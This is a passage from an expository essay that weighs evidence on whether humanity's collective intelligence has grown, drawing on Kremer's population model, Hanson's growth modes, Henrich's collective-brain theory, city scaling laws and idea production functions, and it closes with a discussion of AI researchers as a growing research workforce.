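These plausible causes don't show how much collective ability has grown. Bostrom, quoted on organism.earth, gives an economic measure. In early prehistory, humanity took about a million years to add enough productive capacity to keep another million people alive. By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and today it takes ninety minutes. This measure exaggerates the change, because a large economy adds a fixed amount sooner than a small one even if both grow by the same percentage, so percentage growth rates are a fairer test.

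### More people and more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed a simple reason for growth to speed up. An invention costs the same whether ten people use it or ten million. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a population ten times as large will produce ten times as many inventions, and everybody can use them all. Kremer therefore assumed that technology improves at a rate of *gp*, where *p* is the population and *g* is one person's research productivity. He also assumed that for most of history better technology led to more people, not richer ones. Together these assumptions give

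*growth rate of population = gp / (1 − α)*

where *α*, a number between 0 and 1, describes how much extra workers add to output when the amount of land is fixed.

Kremer estimates from world population since 1,000,000 BC that *g*/(1 − *α*) is about 0.5% a year for every billion people. A world of 100 million people would then start growing at 0.05% a year and, because growth speeds up as population rises, double in 1,000 years. A world of a billion would start at 0.5% and double in 100 years. Both predictions are close to the historical estimates Kremer used, in which population grew from 100 to 200 million between 500 BC and AD 600, and from one to two billion in about 110 years after 1818.

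The formula does much worse for earlier periods. It implies that the population of five million in 5000 BC would have taken 20,000 years to double, but in Kremer's table it doubled in about 1,500. Kremer found some signs of a break around 200 BC and suggested that the settlement of new land might have added to growth before then. If so, part of the early growth had little to do with ideas, since people can spread into empty land with the tools they already have.

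The formula also can't hold forever. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so population would become infinite on a definite date. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve in 1960 and put the date at Friday 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the real population began to fall behind their curve around 1993. Kremer's explanation for such a slowdown is that people eventually have fewer children as they become richer. Population is therefore no longer a useful measure of technology, let alone of intelligence.

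In Kremer's basic model, people do not get better at thinking or working together. Each person is as inventive in 1900 as in 10,000 BC, and the group makes faster progress because more people are trying and everyone copies what works. This is like best-of-N with a shared record of successes. Even if the model is right, it supports only one item on Bostrom's list, the larger population. Kremer also considered that people might become more inventive in larger populations, where they can specialise and meet more colleagues. Growth could then rise more than proportionally with population, with an exponent above 1. His estimates of the exponent ranged from 0.91 to 1.43, and he advised readers to treat them with caution.

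### Regions that the sea separated

World population has only one history, and many other things that changed over time could explain it. Kremer's second test therefore compares separate societies. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world and almost ended contact between them. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have made the most progress by 1500, when European voyages had just restored contact.

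| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Density the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| The Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

In Kremer's assessment, the four regions ranked in the same order by level of technology as by land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers but had tools that Tasmanians lacked. If technology were unrelated to land area, the chance of the two rankings matching would be 1 in 24.

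That is modest evidence, because it rests on four cases and larger landmasses have other advantages. They usually have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same order even if population had no effect on invention.

The exact densities add little evidence. To match the first row, Kremer needed a value of *g*/(1 − *α*) nearly seven times as high as the one from world population, and the model then predicted less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. Raising the value by another 1% would have made the model predict an infinite population for Europe, Asia and Africa before 1500. Kremer acknowledged that the result was very sensitive to its starting assumptions, which he called heroic.

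### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) described the same history as a few long periods, each with its own constant growth rate. He fitted this pattern to estimates of total world output over two million years, and his preferred version has three growth modes.

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
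|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

When Hanson wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years, which he interpreted as the middle of a slow change from farming's growth rate to industry's. So far, growth has not moved closer to the rate he predicted. According to figures in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, world output took about 19 years to double after 2000.

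Hanson also extrapolated to a fourth mode, in which output would double every one to two weeks. In the abstract of the final version, he puts the doubling time in days and calls the evidence for this weak. That evidence consists of three earlier changes in the growth rate, and he obtained the first by comparing the hunting economy with the evolution of larger animal brains.

If Hanson's pattern is right, a few particular changes mattered much more than steady population growth. He tentatively suggests that the industrial mode came from a new way of spreading knowledge, through networks of specialists who write for each other. Before that, ideas mostly travelled with seeds and tools. Such networks would be an improvement in how humanity thinks as a group, so they would support Bostrom better than Kremer's model does.

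Hanson's figures are not independent of Kremer's, because he took most of them from DeLong (1998), who had derived early world output largely from the population estimates Kremer used. Guinnane writes in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that for most countries, the main source's figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's numbers for the period between 10,000 and 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Hanson calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*.

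Errors in the early population estimates are large enough to change whether growth appears to have sped up before 1500. Kremer's table puts the world population in the year 1 at 170 million, which implies growth of 0.037% a year over the previous ten thousand years and 0.061% a year from then until 1500. If the true number was 255 million, the rates were 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slowed down. Other estimates that Kremer reprints for about that date range from 133 million to 300 million. Garfinkel concludes that growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this was part of an older trend.

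In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the figures for the year 1 may be useless. He still thinks continuous acceleration is the better hypothesis, because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are best. Roodman's model, which allows for random shocks, also implies acceleration, with each doubling of world output raising the growth rate by about 46%. Taken literally, the model predicts infinite output, most likely around 2047, but Roodman reads this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than economists assume. He also points out that US output per person has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, which is hard to reconcile with constant acceleration. In a reply to Garfinkel, he grants that growth may have come in episodes, and that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics may be no better than a verbal argument.

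### Books, papers and patents

Publication records are more direct evidence about knowledge than headcounts, and for recent centuries they are much more reliable. Buringh and van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, estimated that western Europe's production of manuscripts and printed books grew by about 1% a year for thirteen centuries. At that rate, production would have grown more than 100,000-fold between 600 and 1800, while Europe's population rose about sevenfold.

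Scientific publishing grew faster than the world economy. Hanson cites counts by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price in which the number of journals doubled about every 15 years from 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Patents have multiplied too. The United States issued its millionth numbered patent in 1911, 75 years after the numbering began, and its ten-millionth in 2018.

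All three series count documents, and a document may contain nothing new. A thousand copies of a prayer book spread one text, and companies often file patents to keep competitors away. Price's narrower measure, the number of important discoveries, doubled about every 20 years, while the number of journals doubled about every 15. Over two centuries, those rates produce a thousandfold increase in discoveries and a ten-thousandfold increase in journals. Even the thousandfold increase depends on who decides what is important. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of significant advances and found that the number of advances did not depend on the number of scientists at all. But people who compile such lists may choose a few great names from each generation, regardless of how much that generation achieved.

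Stored knowledge grew, and people could do more with it. But such knowledge can grow even if the people adding to it get no better at discovering facts. If a village writes down ten useful facts every year, its archive will be ten times as large after a century as after a decade.

### The growth of research teams

Researchers also work in teams more than they used to. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007), in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, analysed 19.9 million papers from five decades and 2.1 million patents. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 in 45 years. Teams also became more common in the social sciences and among inventors. Other researchers cited team papers more often than papers by one author, and the gap widened. In science and engineering, team papers received 1.7 times as many citations in 1955 and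 2.1 times as many in 2000.

This is good evidence that research became more collective, but not that it became more intelligent. Citations measure attention, and a team has more people to publicise its work. Teams also use more labour, which complicates the comparison as it does in experiments with AI agents. The average paper had 3.5 authors, but team papers received only 2.1 times as many citations as solo papers, so teams received fewer citations per author. This doesn't prove that teams wasted effort, because an author may work on several papers at once and some projects are impossible for one person.

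Teams may also have grown because problems have become harder. If a problem requires a chemist, a statistician and a programmer, it may take three people to make the kind of progress that one person could once make alone. Team size would then rise even if groups had not become any better at working together.

### The Flynn effect

Intelligence tests are the only one of these records designed to measure intelligence. During the twentieth century, average scores rose in every country with good data, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Test publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test, which hides the rise, so researchers have to compare people's scores on the same version. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found that overall scores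 had risen by about 2.8 points a decade since 1909. Scores rose by about 4 points a decade on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar material and about 2 points a decade on tests of learned knowledge.

The trend has since reversed in some countries, including Norway, Denmark and Finland. *Flynn Effect and Its Reversal Are Both Environmentally Caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) examined the scores of Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose until the cohorts born in the mid-1970s and then fell. The same rise and fall appeared between brothers, so a change in which families had children can't explain it. The likely causes include schooling, health and how people spend their time.

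Neither trend can explain growth over centuries. If scores had risen by 2.8 points a decade since 1700, the total gain would be 84 points, and the average adult in 1700 would have scored about 16 on a modern IQ test. People with that score could not have run farms or law courts, so either the rise began recently or much of it reflects familiarity with the kind of abstract puzzle that the tests contain.

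More importantly, a test that people take alone doesn't measure how well they work together. Suppose that every employee of a company gains five IQ points while its departments stop sharing information. The average score rises, but the company may get worse at designing products. Conversely, a telephone network can let people whose scores haven't changed solve problems together that they couldn't solve alone. Bates and Gupta found that members' ability does matter in small groups, but nobody has measured how far this relationship holds for a country.

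### Whether greater output means greater intelligence

A critic could accept all these figures and still deny that humanity has become more intelligent, on the view that growth reflects accumulated tools, energy and a larger population. A modern farm produces more grain per worker than a medieval one mainly because it has tractors, fuel and fertiliser, and a country that discovers oil becomes richer without any new ideas.

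The weakest part of the objection is its point about numbers of people. A collective, unlike an individual, can become more capable by adding members, provided that they help solve its problems. Kremer's model describes this kind of gain.

Energy and equipment are a more serious difficulty. Economists account for them by estimating how much of the growth in output comes from additional workers and capital, and attribute the rest to total factor productivity, which corresponds to the level of technology in Kremer's model. This measure removes much of the effect of buying more tractors, but it doesn't isolate intelligence. It also includes the effects of laws, natural resources and measurement errors, and a country can raise it by copying technology. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which is rich because it can use technology from all over the world, most of it invented elsewhere.

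A better measure would be how well a society solves problems that are new to it. Ideally, researchers would give the same unfamiliar problems to groups of equal size from different centuries, with the same tools and the same time. If the later groups did better, group size and equipment could not explain it. Researchers can't run this experiment on the past, but they could start now by giving new problems every decade to groups limited to a fixed set of tools. Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence similarly holds the experts' technology at its 2010 level.

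The time people took to find the cause of a new epidemic is a rough measure of their collective ability. The Black Death reached Europe in 1347. The medical faculty in Paris blamed a conjunction of planets, and nobody identified the bacterium until 1894. Researchers isolated the virus that causes AIDS in 1983, two years after doctors first described the disease. In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus behind COVID-19 less than two weeks after the authorities announced the first cases. Ten times as many physicians in 1348, even with unlimited fuel, would almost certainly have done no better, so more people and energy alone don't explain the improvement. But this measure covers only one kind of problem, and it can't separate the effect of better reasoning from that of microscopes, sequencing machines and the germ theory of disease.

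Whether that matters depends on whether stored knowledge counts as part of intelligence. One reason to exclude it is that people don't usually call a student more intelligent for having been given the answers. Another is that knowledge can be useless, as when a library holds books in a language nobody reads. However, Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, and a society that can look up germ theory performs better against new diseases than one that can't. If people and their tools are judged as one system, libraries are part of its memory. By a performance standard, knowledge should count to the extent that people can find it, understand it and apply it to new problems.

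On this definition, civilisation today is far more intelligent than it was in 1500, and much of the difference may be inherited knowledge. How far that knowledge also makes people better at producing new knowledge is a separate question. It can hardly be answered from Kremer's population data, which are too poor to distinguish reliably between two versions of his model. In one, existing technology makes inventors proportionally more productive, and population growth rises in proportion to population. In the other, existing technology doesn't help inventors at all, and once the model includes capital, population growth rises in proportion to population to the power 0.9.

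Greater collective ability also may not bring better judgement. In a passage on organism.earth, Bostrom says a society with more collective intelligence need not be wiser or better off, where wisdom means getting the important things approximately right. The Manhattan Project, an extraordinary feat of collective problem solving, produced the atomic bomb.

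## Comparisons between large and small societies

If population size and contact make a society more capable, large, well-connected societies should have better technology than small, isolated ones. Kremer's comparison of isolated regions is one test of the effect of population size. Other researchers have compared smaller societies, from islands to cities, at about the same date.

### The collective brain hypothesis

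Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue in *Innovation in the collective brain* that inventions don't depend on individual geniuses any more than a thought depends on a single neuron. People learn most of what they know by copying others, which links them into what the paper calls a collective brain. New techniques come from lucky accidents, small improvements, and above all combining things that already exist. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, have one of the simplest toolkits of any living people, yet their arrows use up to nine materials, according to *The origins of human cumulative culture*. Nobody had to design such an arrow from scratch or fully understand why it works.

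On this view, the rate of innovation depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they copy, and how much their ideas differ. These factors can conflict, because more contact spreads good ideas faster but also makes everyone's ideas more alike, as it did in Derex and Boyd's virus game.

Muthukrishna and Henrich point to explorers who died in unfamiliar places because they lacked the local people's knowledge. These cases are good evidence that individual intelligence can't replace accumulated knowledge, but not that larger societies accumulate more of it, since the local groups were often small.

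### Henrich's model

An earlier paper by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), explains why population size might matter. Its model follows one skill, such as making nets, through a population. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most end up worse than their teacher, because they can see what the teacher does but have to guess at much of the method. A few end up better, through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the next teacher.

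Henrich assumes that learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of very good results. If the most common result is *L* points below the teacher's skill, and *s* measures how widely results vary, the average skill changes in each generation by

*change = −L + s(0.577 + ln N)*

where ln *N* is the natural logarithm of *N*. Copying loses skill, but a larger population has a better best learner. Skill therefore grows only if *N* is greater than *e* to the power (*L*/*s* − 0.577). The table shows an invented example with *s* = 1.

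| People who learn from each other | Easier skill (*L* = 8) | Harder skill (*L* = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.52 | −1.52 |
| 4,000 | +0.87 | −0.13 |
| 10,000 | +1.79 | +0.79 |

A society needs about 1,700 people to keep the easier skill and about 4,500 to keep the harder one. A society of 4,000 would therefore slowly get better at the easier skill and slowly lose the harder one.

The logarithm also means that each additional person helps less than the one before. Doubling the population adds 0.69*s* to the change in skill, whether the population starts at 1,000 or one million. If a skill becomes harder to copy as it improves, a society a thousand times as large can sustain only a skill whose *L* is 6.9*s* higher. The model is therefore better at explaining why tiny societies lose techniques than why very large ones would be vastly more capable. It hardly applies to AI agents, because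 a copied program works as well as the original and needs no minimum population to preserve it.

Critics doubt that anyone learns by copying the most skilled person. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, cite studies in which people in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. In their simulations, population size would have no effect if everyone did so. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that people start with their parents and later learn from anyone clearly better. Aka foragers in central Africa say they learned most skills from a parent, but young men learn to hunt elephants from great hunters. In Henrich's formula, if people copy the best person a share *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the change in skill is multiplied by *p*. Skill then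 grows or declines more slowly, but the population needed to maintain it stays the same, so the objection succeeds only if almost nobody learns from experts.

*Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) raises a more serious doubt about the long tail, objecting that the model works only with implausibly high levels of skill. In a population of 4,000, the Gumbel distribution puts the best learner about 6.5 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 3.6 for a normal distribution. Vaesen had earlier found that a normal distribution gives the same kind of result, though population size matters somewhat less.

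Henrich and colleagues also cite Adrian Bell's field study of women in Tonga learning a weaving technique. The women's skills fitted a Gumbel distribution, and Bell's estimates of *L* and *s* implied that the technique could easily decline if the teachers weren't skilled enough. Tongans had lost the technique after European contact and were reconstructing it from a tattered museum specimen.

### The Tasmanian case

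Henrich developed the model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there in the eighteenth century, according to an article quoted in Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012). Henrich reports that they had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers.

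Excavations suggest that Tasmanians once made more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools and fish bones both disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Henrich argues that this happened because isolation left too few people to maintain the harder skills.

Researchers dispute how much the Tasmanians lost. One archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the islanders may never have fished. Henrich answers that it would be just as puzzling if people on such a coast had never learned to fish. That may be so, but in that case fishing would not be a skill they lost.

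Vaesen and colleagues argue that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians later made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which were harder to make. If the model were right, those skills should have disappeared first.

A tool that is easy to make may still fall out of use if it belongs to a difficult craft. Losing one step can make the rest useless, as a bow is useless to someone who can't make a bowstring. Wear marks on similar tools suggest that people used some of the Tasmanian bone points to make warm clothing, and Europeans later found Tasmanians wearing loose wallaby skins. But the evidence for the earlier clothing is indirect. The last bone tools also disappeared at least 6,000 years after the island's isolation,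 and changes in climate or diet could have made them less useful by then. Tasmania is a possible example of Henrich's process, but the archaeology doesn't establish it. Kremer's comparison isn't separate evidence, because Tasmania is one of his four isolated regions.

### Toolkits in Oceania

Islands make it easier to tell who could have learned from whom. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island societies around the time of early European contact. They counted the tools and the working parts of each. The science writer Matt Ridley gives the example of a stick for prying clams off a reef, which counted as one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever, which counted as 16.

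Larger populations had more kinds of tool, and their tools had more parts. The correlation between population and number of kinds of tool, both on a logarithmic scale, was 0.81. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. A society twice as large as another typically had about 21% more kinds. The correlation among the other nine societies is still 0.72 without Hawaii, which is so much larger than the rest that it could have created the pattern by itself.

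Contact with other islands also seems to have increased the number of tools a society had. The data set, which RDocumentation describes, classifies each society's contact as high or low. Four of the five high-contact societies had more tools than their population alone would predict, and four of the five low-contact ones had fewer.

But with only ten cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.95. The cases also aren't fully independent, because the people of Hawaii, Tonga and Tikopia descend from the same Polynesian seafarers and inherited many of the same fishing methods. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* denies that the Oceanian data support Henrich's model at all.

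### Why studies of hunter-gatherers disagree

Most studies of hunter-gatherers have found no link between population and toolkit complexity. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population against at least one rival explanation. Kline and Boyd's was one of only two that supported population as the explanation. In four of the others, only environmental risk predicted toolkit complexity. The proposed reason, described in *Tool use as adaptation*, is that specialised tools protect people against running out of food, so people in riskier places make more of them. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) likewise reports that risk predicts hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population density does.

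The other favourable study, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, covered 40 groups of farmers and herders. Population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts, while the risk of food shortage explained no additional variation. Mark Collard, a leading critic of the population hypothesis, co-wrote the study, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result.

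Henrich and colleagues reply that the unfavourable studies measured the wrong population. The theory concerns the number of people who share knowledge, which may be far larger than one band or village. One of the studies treated neighbouring peoples of western North America as separate cases, although they traded widely and several used the same shell money. The Panamint Shoshoni were counted as one isolated society, although five other Shoshoni communities lived around them. Henrich and colleagues compare this to counting the tools used in different American cities, finding similar numbers, and concluding that population has no effect on technology.

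The population figures were also poor. Nearly all the unfavourable results relied on one source. Henrich and colleagues compared 15 of its figures with those of an author who had used only actual counts, and just one matched. For the North Foothills Yokuts, one source gives 360 people and the other 3,900. Errors of this size would hide a real correlation.

This is a convincing reason not to treat the negative studies as a refutation, but it makes the theory harder to test. If nobody can measure how many people shared knowledge on a continent, continental data can't support the theory either, and only a small number of islands remain to test it with. The reply also doesn't weaken the findings about risk, which don't depend on the population figures. Henrich and colleagues accept that the environment also matters, so both explanations may be partly right.

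Even a reliable correlation would not establish the mechanism. Vaesen and colleagues point out that larger societies have more specialists, who can practise one craft all day, and that neither favourable study accounted for this. Testing Henrich's model requires separating the effect of specialisation from the effect of having more people to copy. The distinction matters less for whether large groups are more capable, because specialisation is one way a group can benefit from its size.

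Counting a tool's parts is also a crude way to measure ability. Inuit hunters attached floats to their harpoons to stop seals from diving, but too many floats would have made the harpoon harder to use.

### Cities

Cities provide hundreds of cases instead of ten. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, found that many urban quantities follow the formula

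*Y = cNᵝ*

where *Y* is a city's total output, *N* is its population, *c* is a constant for the whole group of cities, and *β* determines how fast output rises with size. If *β* is 1, a city twice as large produces twice as much. If *β* is 1.15, it produces 2 to the power 1.15, or about 2.2, times as much, so output per person is 11% higher. In American metropolitan areas, Bettencourt and colleagues estimated *β* at 1.27 for new patents and 1.12 for wages. They also found 1.16 for serious crime, which suggests that people in larger cities have more dealings with each other of every kind, good and bad.

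Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow like a city. With a scaling exponent of *β* = 1.15, a population a thousand times as large would have 2,800 times the output. Nearly all of that increase would come from having more members, since output per person would rise only 2.8-fold.

The estimates depend on where researchers draw a city's boundary. Suppose commuters from outside a city's official limits add 20% to its output. Output per resident then looks 20% higher than it should, an error bigger than the advantage of doubling the population. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues, 2015) tested thousands of possible boundaries for the cities of England and Wales. Most of the quantities it examined rose in proportion to population. For the others, the exponent varied considerably with the boundary.

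Large cities also attract unusually productive people. If an engineer who would have registered ten patents in a small town registers the same ten in London, London looks more inventive but the country gains no patents. Keuschnigg, Mutgan and Hedström (2019), in *Urban scaling and the regional divide*, used Swedish population registers to separate the effect of living in a city from differences in who lives there. They concluded that social interaction explained only about half of the rise in wages with city size. If social interaction also explained only half of the rise in output per person at *β* = 1.15, doubling a city's population would raise output per person by about 5% instead of 11%.

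Moving to a city can make people more productive. *Learning by Working in Big Cities* (De la Roca and Puga, 2017) found that workers in Spain's largest cities were not noticeably more able to begin with than workers elsewhere. They gained more valuable experience there and kept much of the benefit after they left. Because the study followed the same workers from place to place, it is better evidence that contact improves people's skills than any comparison of city totals. But it measured earnings, which are only loosely related to invention.

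### Which way the cause runs

Better technology also makes populations larger, as Kremer assumed. An island whose people invent a better net can feed more children, so its population and toolkit would grow together even if population size had no effect on invention. Similarly, a city with a successful industry attracts workers. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* notes that models usually treat population size as independent of culture, although farming, medicine and birth control all affect it.

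Both effects may operate at once. In the model from *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, two populations that meet can combine their inventions. Some combinations let the land support more people, who then sustain a larger stock of culture. When population and technology increase each other, a strong correlation between them doesn't show how much each effect contributes to it.

Kremer's comparison partly avoids this problem by ranking regions by land area, which didn't depend on inventions, but large regions have other advantages. Studying languages is another way to avoid it. Henrich and colleagues cite a study of Polynesian languages in which larger populations gained new basic words faster and smaller ones lost words faster. New words are unlikely to increase the food supply, so population size probably influenced vocabulary rather than the reverse. But a language that changes quickly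 doesn't make its speakers better at solving problems.

Comparisons between societies can make it plausible that size and contact help, particularly where several kinds of evidence agree, but they can't reliably measure how much a society gains each time its size doubles.

Experiments can control size directly. In the tests of Avalon-M1, the researchers capped the number of agents and used copies of one model for all of them, so larger organisations could not have grown through earlier success or done better by recruiting more talented members. Zarov and colleagues found that the way output rose with size depended on how open-ended the task was, which makes it doubtful that any single exponent describes collective work in general. Their largest organisations had nine agents, far too few to test what happens in a population the size of a city.

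## Limits from coordination and from harder problems

Each mind added to a collective may help less than the one before, because members of a large group get in each other's way and because a group that keeps solving problems is left with harder ones. Either effect could slow a collective down without stopping it, so diminishing returns do not by themselves show that there is a limit to what it can achieve.

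### The idea production function

Economists combine both effects in one formula, the idea production function:

*growth in knowledge = δ L^λ A^φ*

*A* is the stock of knowledge, or the level of technology, and the left-hand side is the amount research adds to it each year. *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is how productive each of them is. The exponent *λ*, parallelizability, determines how much faster research goes when more people do it at once. The exponent *φ* describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more, which becomes easier if *φ* is positive and harder if it is negative. In Kremer's basic model, both exponents are 1.

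Suppose 10,000 researchers work at the same time. If *λ* is 1, they make progress 10,000 times as fast as one researcher. Overlap in their work reduces this to about 630 times if *λ* is 0.7, and to 100 times if it is 0.5. Even at these lower values, the pace has no ceiling. At *λ* = 0.5, quadrupling a workforce of any size doubles its pace.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the version that economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, which replaces *φ* with 1 − *β*. A *λ* below 1 represents "stepping on toes", where researchers duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating. A positive *β* represents "fishing out", where later ideas are harder to find. For example, if *β* is 1, each doubling of technology halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can produce.

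### Evidence that problems get harder

Computer chips are the best-known example of fishing out. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend called Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that keeping up this pace in the 2010s took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity, or percentage growth per researcher, in farming and medicine. In the United States as a whole, research effort grew about 23-fold after the 1930s while the economy's productivity growth slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of about 41.

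Some of this decline may be due to crowding. If *λ* is 0.5, 18 times as many chip researchers do only about four times as much effective research, so chip problems became about four times harder rather than 18 times. The historical totals alone aren't enough to separate the effect of crowding from that of harder problems.

Chips also show that research productivity can fall steeply even when the fishing-out effect is mild. Assuming that *λ* is 1, Bloom and colleagues put *β* at about 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the whole economy. Each doubling of chip density therefore increased the research needed for the next percentage gain by only about 15%, but density doubled so many times that research productivity fell a long way. For the economy, each doubling of productivity multiplies the research needed for the next percentage gain by more than eight. Progress continued in both cases, and each doubling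 of chip density added more transistors than all the earlier doublings combined.

Problems get harder partly because people have to learn what is already known before they can add to it. The economist Benjamin Jones (2009) called this *The Burden of Knowledge*, and found that American inventors were making their first inventions later, specialising more and working in larger teams. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he estimated that great innovators at the end of the twentieth century began producing major ideas about eight years later than those at its beginning, and did not make up for the late start. An eight-year delay removes almost a quarter of a career that would otherwise run from 25 to 60.

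The learning people need before they can do new research would limit progress if it took a whole career. People avoid that by learning narrower fields and relying on colleagues for the rest, which requires more coordination. This burden depends on how people learn, however, so it may hardly affect AI models, whose copies all start with the same knowledge.

The evidence from citations is more disputed. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, examined 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They called a paper disruptive if later work cited it without also citing the older papers it was based on, as though it had replaced them. The average score for papers, on an index from −1 to 1, fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010.

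Holst and colleagues (2024) objected, in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, that many papers in the data had no recorded references. These papers automatically get the highest possible score, because no later paper can be recorded as citing both them and their references. They are more common among the older records, which could create a false decline. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains after excluding these papers. Some decline is therefore likely, but its size is much less certain than the original figures suggested. Park and colleagues had also found that the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed roughly constant. If so, science was still producing breakthroughs at about the same rate, but with far more papers published for each one.

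### Shrinking populations and AI researchers

If ideas keep getting harder to find, steady growth requires a growing number of researchers. In the long run, technology grows at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of the research workforce. For most of the past two centuries, that workforce grew because the population grew and a larger share of people did research, but neither the population nor that share can rise forever. In 2024 the United Nations projected that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline.

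In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Charles Jones (2022) showed that a lasting decline in population would produce a real ceiling. For example, suppose *λ* is 1, *β* is 3, and technology is now improving by 1% a year.

| Research workforce | Time for technology to double | Time for it to double again |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by 3% a year | 69 years | 69 years |
| Stays the same | 233 years | 1,867 years |
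| Shrinks by 1% a year | Never (the total gain approaches 59%) | Never |

A constant research workforce makes slower and slower progress, but can reach any level of technology given enough time. A workforce that shrinks by a constant percentage each year can't, because it does only a finite amount of research even over an infinite future. This limit disappears if the population levels off instead of shrinking towards zero, and people could delay reaching it by moving more workers into research.

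AI agents could remove this limit, since their number doesn't depend on births. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the same budget would pay for about a million times as many copies of a given model after ten years. If *λ* is between 0.5 and 0.7, a research workforce that much larger would work 1,000 to 16,000 times as fast. The actual increase could be much smaller, because companies may prefer larger models that cost more to run.

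*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth, since they let the same chips run more AI researchers. More capable models let research achieve more but don't add researchers. In the growth model, exponential growth can't continue if the number of AI researchers is fixed, just as it can't with a fixed human population.

The AI researchers would also have to be able to do all the essential work. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* explains a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which growth accelerates only if automation is complete. If important tasks still need people, growth stays steady because those tasks limit the overall pace. A billion agents that design drugs, for example, would still have to wait for doctors to run the trials. In that case, a falling human population would still matter,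 though less than if people did all the research.

### The cost of working together

A group of *n* people has *n(n − 1)/2* pairs, so 10 people can have 45 separate conversations, 100 people 4,950, and 10,000 people almost 50 million. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain why software projects so often ran late. His best-known conclusion, Brooks's law, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training from people who are already busy, managers have to divide the work again, and more people have to be kept informed.

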